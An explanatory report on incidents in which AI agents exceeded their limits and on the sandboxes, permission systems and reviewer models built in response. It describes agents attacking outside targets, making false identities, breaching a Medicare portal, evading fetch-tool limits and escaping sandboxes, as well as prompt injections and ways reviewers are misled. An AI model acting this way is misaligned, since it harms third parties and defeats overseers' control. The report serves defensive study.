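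Anthropic tested a new system that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's biased argument that everything was simulated. Limiting access has an advantage over judging behaviour here, because a block on outgoing connections doesn't depend on how a model or monitor interprets the situation.

### AISI gave its agents the internet on purpose

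AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to learn what a person could do with a model in a real cyberattack. From July 25 to 28, agents in one of these tests targeted people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

In *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Dunton (2026) reports that the incident involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They also created false online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who would have to approve the code.

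AISI's technical paper, as quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It also says the actions affected real people and organisations, which is compatible with AISI's account if the effects were no worse than wasted time and worry.

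AISI discovered the behaviour during its own testing and published its report on August 4, a week after the test. Anthropic took much longer to find its incidents, some of which were months old when it found them.

The case also weakens Anthropic's original explanation, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, not left a connection open by mistake. The model exceeded its task both in this case and when it was supposed to have no internet access.

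A closed environment would have prevented all of this, but AISI would then have been running a different test. AISI could have compromised by letting the agents read web pages but not create accounts or post anything. That would have stopped the false identities and the proposed code, but AISI would not have learned that its agents would attempt these things unless it had built imitation websites for them to use.

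### Public websites and the Medicare portal

Agents have also caused trouble on ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

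Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. In one case, described in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

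Read-only access to the web would have stopped the police tip, because the agent could have seen the form but not submitted it. It would have helped less with the restricted data, because the website set that limit and the agent got past it partly by using its permission to read web pages. The evaded fetch tool shows a general risk of partial restrictions. Its limits blocked some ways of reaching a page but left others open, a gap that wouldn't exist in an environment with no connection.

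In a more serious case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A list of permitted websites would have kept the agent away from the portal if its task had nothing to do with the site. If the task did involve Australian health data, the list might well have included the portal, and only the portal's own defences or someone watching the agent could have stopped the breach. Neither kind of limit would have shortened the three months it took the government to find out. Developers have to keep records of what their agents do, read them and tell the people affected to shorten that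 delay.

### The restrictions that followed

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and each environment supplies the tasks and tools. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

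Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. Testers run each cyber evaluation in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox can connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. Testers verify this setup before every evaluation.

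Before a test begins, they also have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses and try to escape, under close human supervision. They check that each problem has a solution, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task is impossible. OpenAI's 198 unsolved problems show why this check matters. During the test, a monitor that knows the permitted scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model goes outside that scope.

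Prompts must now state which targets and actions are in scope, and they must phrase the limits as instructions. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no internet access and then gets online, it has a reason to conclude that the internet it sees is fake. An instruction still applies when the sandbox fails to block access. A reckless model may still disregard the instruction, so Anthropic uses it alongside the sandbox.

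OpenAI made similar changes. It is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that one compromised service does not by itself open a route to the internet. Its monitoring must now cover the reasoning of all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol during training and evaluations that involve tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and on August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold.

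Badly designed training tasks can teach a model to look for ways around its limits, which makes every sandbox harder to defend. Pausing and repairing training environments is meant to prevent this, unlike sealing sandboxes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in training environments contributed to its own incidents but has not shown that they did.

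In October, Anthropic extended the restrictions beyond cyber testing. When it disclosed the cases on public websites, it also announced that it had cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. IANS describes the change more narrowly, as a restriction on some types of internet access during testing. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests.

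With these limits, testers are again evaluating a weaker system than the one customers will use, and a simulated website may not provoke the same behaviour as a real one. Anthropic therefore still allows some outside evaluations to use the internet. Before an unreleased model gets that access, Anthropic and the tester have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

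## How are limits on tools enforced?

A test environment can be cut off from the internet, but a coding agent in daily use needs finer limits because its work requires some of the access that could do harm. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how agents get and use authority, apply least privilege at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it chose, what inputs go into the call, what data comes back, and what authority a subagent receives.

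### One tool call at five levels

Suppose the failing test breaks only on certain orders, and the coding agent asks to look one up in a database.

A database request can succeed only if the harness offers a database tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives a reason to leave out tools that a task doesn't need: once a model can see a high-risk tool, a prompt injection, an invented plan or a single wrong step can trigger it. The harness also has to refuse calls to hidden tools, since models sometimes request tools that aren't on their list.

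An agent may not need every permitted tool at every step. For example, if it doesn't need to open a database until it has run a test, the harness could withhold the database tool until then.

The harness can also check the inputs, because the same tool can be harmless or disastrous depending on what it is given. For example, the harness might allow queries that read orders from a test copy of the database, and block any that change a record or open the payroll table.

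If the query runs, the tool can return five matching orders instead of the whole table, with the customers' names blanked out. The results become part of the model's input, and a later tool call could send them elsewhere.

The agent may then start a subagent to look for the same bug in other files. The subagent needs to read code but does not need the database. Many systems cannot limit its access in this way. Surapani and colleagues found that in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, one agent calls another under permissions attached to a fixed role, rather than a narrower version of the permissions the user delegated. Credentials called macaroons partly solve this problem. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions but not remove them, so an agent can make a more restricted copy for its subagent.

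Software can make these checks in at least six places: next to the model, in the harness, around an individual tool, at the server that offers the tool, in the sandbox, and at the service that carries out the request. Each place has different information. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The harness can determine that this request came from the invitation and that the user never asked for any email. A check around the email tool has access only to the recipient. The email service receives a valid credential and an outside address, so it must either refuse all outside email or let this message through.

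However, a check in the harness is easier to bypass than one in the service, because a subagent might call the email tool by another route. A check in the service can cover every request that reaches it, whichever route the request took. There is good reason to have both, since checks close to the model tend to have more information about the task and those close to the data are harder to avoid.

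### The boundaries around OpenAI's coding agents

In May, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration that it uses for its own staff's coding agents.

| Setting | What it permits | What it blocks or holds for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox modes | Read-only work, or edits and commands within set folders | The mode with no sandbox |
| Writable folder | Edits to any project in the programmer's development folder | Edits elsewhere, without approval |
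| Web search | Copies of pages that OpenAI has stored | Live pages |
| Local connections | Contact with programs on the same machine, such as a test server | Nothing |
| Allowed sites | Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own subdomains | Unfamiliar sites, without approval |
| Denied site | Nothing | Pastebin, where anyone can post text |
| Login | Use through the company's ChatGPT workspace | Use through other accounts |
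| GitHub command rule | Viewing and listing pull requests, outside the sandbox and without approval | Nothing |
| Kubernetes command rule | Inspecting programs that run on the company's servers and reading their logs, on the same terms | Nothing |

A sandbox blocks writes outside its permitted folders, even if the command is buried in a script that the agent downloaded. OpenAI's sandbox gives the agent fairly wide access, since a development folder may hold dozens of projects, and an agent repairing one could damage another. A sandbox also applies the same limits whatever the purpose of an action. Surapani and colleagues point out that it can stop a command that would erase the whole disk but can't determine whether the user's task calls for a particular email.

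OpenAI's network rules include a short allowlist of destinations the agent may contact without asking and a list of forbidden destinations, such as Pastebin. Unfamiliar sites need approval anyway, so forbidding Pastebin mainly prevents someone from approving it by mistake. Stored copies of web pages reduce another risk, because the agent can read a page without sending anything to the site. They don't prevent prompt injection, since the stored copy may include the malicious text.

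An allowlist restricts where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which instructions in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Everything happened on GitHub, which most programmers would put on their allowlist. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented the attack.

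The simplest credential is a fixed key that works for anyone who holds it, often until someone cancels it. OAuth, a standard that apps use to request access to data such as your calendar, issues narrower credentials called tokens, which expire and cover only certain kinds of action. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when a call needs them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

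Expiry dates are an imperfect limit on access because they depend on time, not on when the task ends. A one-hour token remains valid for 50 minutes after a ten-minute job, and a job that runs longer than an hour may lose access before it finishes. OpenAI keeps its agents' credentials in the operating system's secure store and ties each login to the company's workspace, where it can keep records. These settings protect credentials such as GitHub tokens but don't limit what an agent can do with them.

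The command rules cover commands that the sandbox would otherwise obstruct. Each rule matches the beginning of a command, so the rule that lets the agent view pull requests freely doesn't match a command to merge one. OpenAI says that its rules can also block dangerous commands or require approval for them, though both published samples only allow commands.

Even a rule for harmless-looking commands can be too broad. For example, one Kubernetes rule allows any command that starts with "kubectl get", which programmers use to list what is running. That command can also display stored passwords if the programmer's account can access them and no other rule forbids it.

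Some of these limits would do little if users could turn them off, so OpenAI puts the permitted sandbox modes and the network rules in a requirements file that administrators control and users cannot override. The writable folder is set in the ordinary configuration file, so it seems to be a default rather than a fixed limit. OpenAI can also vary the requirements by team, which lets it test a stricter setting on a few people first.

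*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining rules about tool calls with a sandbox. The rules reduce what the agent can attempt, and the sandbox contains the damage if a permitted command does something unexpected.

### Permissions worked out for each task

OpenAI's settings stay the same whether the agent is fixing a spelling mistake or rebuilding a payment system. Researchers have built systems that work out new permissions for each task, with varying precision.

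The simplest approach is to limit tools by type of task. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a system that does this for OpenClaw. OpenClaw normally provides at least 15 tools in every session, including a command line, even when the user only wants a document summarized. AgentWarden predicts the type of task from the user's first message, shows the agent only the relevant tools and blocks calls to the rest. For summaries, this removed 73% of the tools.

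AgentWarden gave almost no protection against prompt injection on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated chores. Attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the tools' output, while AgentWarden controls which tools the agent calls. The attacks also often need only the tools that the task itself requires. If an assistant has to send an email for its user, hiding the other tools won't stop it from emailing an attacker.

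In a separate run of 500 tasks, AgentWarden also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. It refused every command-line call in that run, so it would be useless for a coding agent in this form.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an agent's tools at every step. Before anyone uses the agent, AgenTRIM examines its code and tests each tool to learn what it actually does, then labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist.

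When the agent later proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all its low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it asked for. If it mixes the two, the high-risk calls wait until a later step. A second model judges each high-risk call using a short summary of the task's progress. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, because an attacker may have corrupted it.

On AgentDojo, Betser and colleagues report fewer successful attacks than with any of the benchmark's built-in defences, and more completed tasks than with no defence. They also report more completed tasks than leading rival systems, including CaMeL and Progent, with a low rate of successful attacks. They took the rivals' results from those systems' own papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the advantage. The summary that the judge relies on draws partly on tool results, so a clever injection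 might still influence it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts the inputs to each call. In its main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A model writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. Once it knows the account name, it narrows the policy to allow messages only to that account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

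The model that writes the policies could be manipulated by the same injection. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that solves problems in formal logic, to check whether a new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, the update needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second set of tests, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained as useful, but Betser and colleagues see a clear loss of usefulness in Progent's results. AgentWarden and Progent started from very different attack rates, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the size of the gap between them still suggests that rules about inputs matter a great deal.

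These results depend on someone refusing bad requests to widen a policy. An organisation can set Progent to approve all such requests automatically, which would give an injection a way around the limits. People can also write the policies by hand, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that this is error-prone.

The most precise system is PAuth, designed for services such as banks (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, *Beyond OAuth*, 2026). With OAuth, a bank can check whether the agent may make transfers, but not whether the user asked to send $100 to Bob. PAuth gives the user's request to each service involved, and the service uses its own language model to work out which call to expect.

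Suppose a user with accounts at two banks, Citi and Chase, asks an agent to check the Citi balance and transfer a quarter of that amount from Chase to Citi. Chase will then accept a transfer to Citi equal to the balance divided by four. If Citi reports a balance of $400, it signs that figure so that the agent can't alter it. Chase accepts a transfer of $100 to Citi but asks the user about any call that doesn't match, such as a transfer of $101 or a transfer of $100 to anyone else.

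PAuth accepted all the calls needed for 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that the researchers had made wrong, for example by changing the amount, but the test problems were fairly clean. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous and that the user checks it carefully, and every service would have to adopt the system and run a capable model. The method suits payments and bookings much better than programming, where a request like "Fix the failing test" doesn't specify which file the agent will need to edit.

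MiniScope works with the permissions that services already offer. Some of these include others, as permission to manage a calendar includes permission to read it. MiniScope uses this ordering to solve an optimisation problem, finding the least permissive set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is always a single least permissive set. Permission to read every file and permission to delete one file, for example, are hard to rank, and any such system has to settle these cases by assigning numbers to the permissions.

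*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measured how often such estimates leave an agent without a permission it needs, using 600 tasks at an invented company, 100 of them reserved for testing. A small language model read each task and predicted which of 15 permissions the task required. An agent received a permission only if the model had predicted it, the agent's department was entitled to it, and no rule forbade the combination.

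Limits by department alone removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by how dangerous they were. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but that figure includes useful permissions, and 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

On its own, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission from fewer tasks than the small model did (11% compared with 21%), but granted an unnecessary one to more (42% compared with 23%). No version fully met the standard for practical use that the researcher had set before the experiment, which allowed fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission.

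If agents have to stop and ask for more access in a fifth of tasks, users may well go back to granting broad permissions. Before enforcing limits, a company could log the requests they would block, while still allowing them, to see which additional permissions its agents need.

### Models often choose more power than they need

Even with good limits, an agent usually has several permitted ways to do a job. In the test mentioned earlier, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios. Each of the 544 scenarios offered six simulated tools, three ordinary and three more powerful than the task required. In one, the agent had to change an employee's manager and could either use the normal personnel form or edit the database directly, bypassing the usual checks.

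Two models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, as real ones do. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made such a choice in 64.9% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in fewer than 10%. Developers have since released stronger models, and these rates may not apply to them.

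Errors seem to be the main trigger for choosing a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A person locked out of the normal system might do the same, but a good employee would wait a minute and try again.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They ran the same scenarios on eight models with no help, with the labels, with an instruction to follow least privilege, and with both. The instruction also told the model to retry a failed tool before using a stronger one. In their version, each ordinary tool failed once and worked on the second try.

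The labels reduced over-privileged choices on nearly every model, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels that gave response times did not reduce them on any model, so the information about privilege evidently made the difference. But the official measure stops counting once the agent has tried each ordinary tool, and many agents simply tried all three once and then used a powerful one. The share of tasks that agents finished without any powerful tool is a better guide. The results for the five larger models were:

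| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone did little for most of these models, but the instruction helped all five. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the work undone. Its low scores therefore don't mean that it often misused its tools.

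Training may help too. Yang and colleagues report that training models to prefer narrower tools greatly reduced the problem. However, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training in a different environment had almost no effect by itself on the rate in these scenarios (45.2% before, 45.0% after). With an added instruction, the rate fell to 41.2% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one. What a model learns in one setting may carry over only weakly to another.

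### What outside enforcement can and cannot stop

An instruction is a weaker limit than a block. In the experiment with labels, Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios when given both the labels and the instruction. If the harness had withheld those tools, the figure would have been zero, and every task would still have been possible. In Sidik and Rokach's tests, one small model responded to a prompt injection by requesting dangerous commands, which AgentWarden blocked. A stronger model refused the same attack on its own, so the block mattered more for the weaker model.

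The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for answer quality but not for irreversible actions. Better-behaved models still help, because they make fewer requests that the outer checks have to catch.

External enforcement is only as good as its rules, and good rules are hard to write when the task is unclear. If a user asks an agent to "sort out the invoices", the agent might need to read them, correct them or pay them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models had to infer the permissions for a task. The models left out some permissions the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making the models more cautious overall would probably reduce the inappropriate permissions but increase the omissions. For a vague request, it may be better to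 start with read-only access and ask the user before allowing any changes.

Harmful combinations of permitted actions are harder to handle. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send an email, but doing both can leak the file. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found that none limits what an agent can learn or do through many permitted calls, relative to its original task. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, solve part of the problem.

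One simple rule is never to let an agent combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose applying this rule to everything the agent has had access to during a session. Taking away an agent's permission to read a file doesn't remove the contents from its memory, so the agent should not then gain permission to send email. They have not yet tested the proposal.

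Rules about combinations can also block a lot of legitimate work. The task-based scoping study had three such rules, one of which removed web access from agents that could also read the company database. The rules had no effect while the small model chose permissions, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When the researcher bypassed the model and relied on department limits, the rules blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments.

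Almost all of these tasks needed only one permission from the pair. The agent held the other only because its department was entitled to it. A rule that stopped the agent only when it tried to use both would have let 56 of the 57 blocked tasks continue, but the study didn't test such a rule.

Finally, a well-designed limit fails if someone sets it up wrongly, as happened with the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Pirch and colleagues found that using the four personal agents they examined safely required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. In all four, the code that checks access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code may be able to disable the access checks. The researchers recommend separating these functions in agents, as operating systems have done for decades.

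A correct configuration can also go out of date. If the supplier of an outside tool adds a new function, the agent's access grows even though the company hasn't changed its code. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking permissions again whenever a tool changes. OpenAI logs its agents' tool results, approval decisions and blocked connections, and uses the logs to find settings that need adjusting. The logs are most useful for finding limits that are too tight, because those cause many refusals. Someone has to test for limits that are too loose by trying actions that should be blocked, since those limits don't cause refusals that would show up in the logs.

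## Should a person or another model approve the exceptions?

Even well-designed limits leave exceptions, such as an agent's request to contact an unfamiliar site. Coding agents have usually handled these with an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses one action before the agent takes it. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a reviewing model that allows or blocks the action in the person's place.

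### How people respond to approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts they receive, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That does not by itself prove carelessness, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command. The comparison is imperfect because users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

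Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent gives it. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the command line. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

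OpenAI noticed the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always let Codex start a second copy of itself with no limits.

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting prompts without reading them, and it grows with the number of prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overstate their diligence.

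Programmers who review code carefully don't seem to bring the same care to approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who use agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Programmers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than other programmers. The reason isn't clear from the survey, though heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

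Even an attentive user can't tell from some approval prompts what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script authorises any code the script contains.

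### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

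The people reviewing commands stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a model as the reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many times only one of the two objected, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

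If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, the testers would have stopped only six that auto mode allowed. About one command in ten would have passed both reviews.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

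### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions so that the reviewing model has to consider only some of them.

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, pass at once. So do actions that a narrow rule of the user's allows. Auto mode sets aside broad rules like the ones for Python, which would otherwise let the most powerful commands skip the review.
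2. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass, because the programmer can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and new subagents, goes to a fast filter. The reviewing model answers with a single yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the model considers the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

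After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decisions go back to the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It leaves out the tools' output because prompt injections arrive there. A separate check scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious text. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and output also made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

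Without the tool output, the reviewer cannot check some of the agent's actions. For example, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the number came from a list of the user's jobs or the agent invented it.

Auto mode reviews a subagent's assignment before the subagent starts, because a reviewer would otherwise treat the main agent's instructions as the user's own. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case a prompt injection redirected the subagent while it was working.

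The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletions, disabling logs and sending internal data outside the company. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the particular action, not just a related one. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" should not count as permission to delete branches from a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, which includes sending secrets to outside services. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

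Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In the first, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (units in which a computing cluster runs its software) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. After each block, Claude found a safer way or consulted the user. A credential that could not grant administrator roles would have prevented the third case without a reviewer.

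### The error rates, and how little 52 cases can establish

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. In March 2026, Anthropic published these results:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
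| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Without it, auto mode would block about one harmless action in 12 instead of one in 250, and many users would probably turn it off.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52 overeager actions. If the 52 were a random sample of all such actions, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 9% to 30%. The estimate of the false positive rate is far more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

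The 52 cases were not a random sample either, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This excluded overeager actions that nobody noticed. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so the true rate could fall outside it because of how the cases were selected.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, the reviewer treats a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version it tried outweighed the benefits.

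### OpenAI reviews only what leaves the sandbox

When Codex needs approval to act outside its sandbox, Auto-review leaves the decision to a separate agent instead of the user. This agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review assessed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, or 240 times as often.

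These numbers measure convenience, not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or whether anything harmful happened inside the sandbox. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. Some of those users presumably hadn't read the requests, so agreeing with them is weak evidence of good judgement.

OpenAI measured safety using mostly artificial cases and calculated recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions. For prompt injections, it was 99.3% when the set covered only attempts to run hostile code or send data out, and 90.2% when it also covered attempts to delete or tamper with data. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases in this wider set were not serious. On the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, recall was 96.1%, with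 a session counted as a success if the reviewer denied at least one action in it.

Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in OpenAI's artificial cases, and auto mode missed 17% in Anthropic's real ones. We can't conclude from this that Auto-review misses fewer, because the two sets of cases were different in kind and the interval around Anthropic's figure includes OpenAI's.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that testers had misled it into approving commands. They also say it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

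### How fair is the comparison with people?

Both companies sell these products, and customers get more from an agent that stops less often. Anthropic links auto mode to about 25% more pull requests. It also produced or commissioned most of the evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval.

The most impressive result, 89% against 13.6%, comes from testers who were not working on their own code. A programmer who stood to lose a week's work would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real overeager action often looks like a sensible step towards the user's goal, so both people and models may find it harder to judge.

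Human reviewers did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven.

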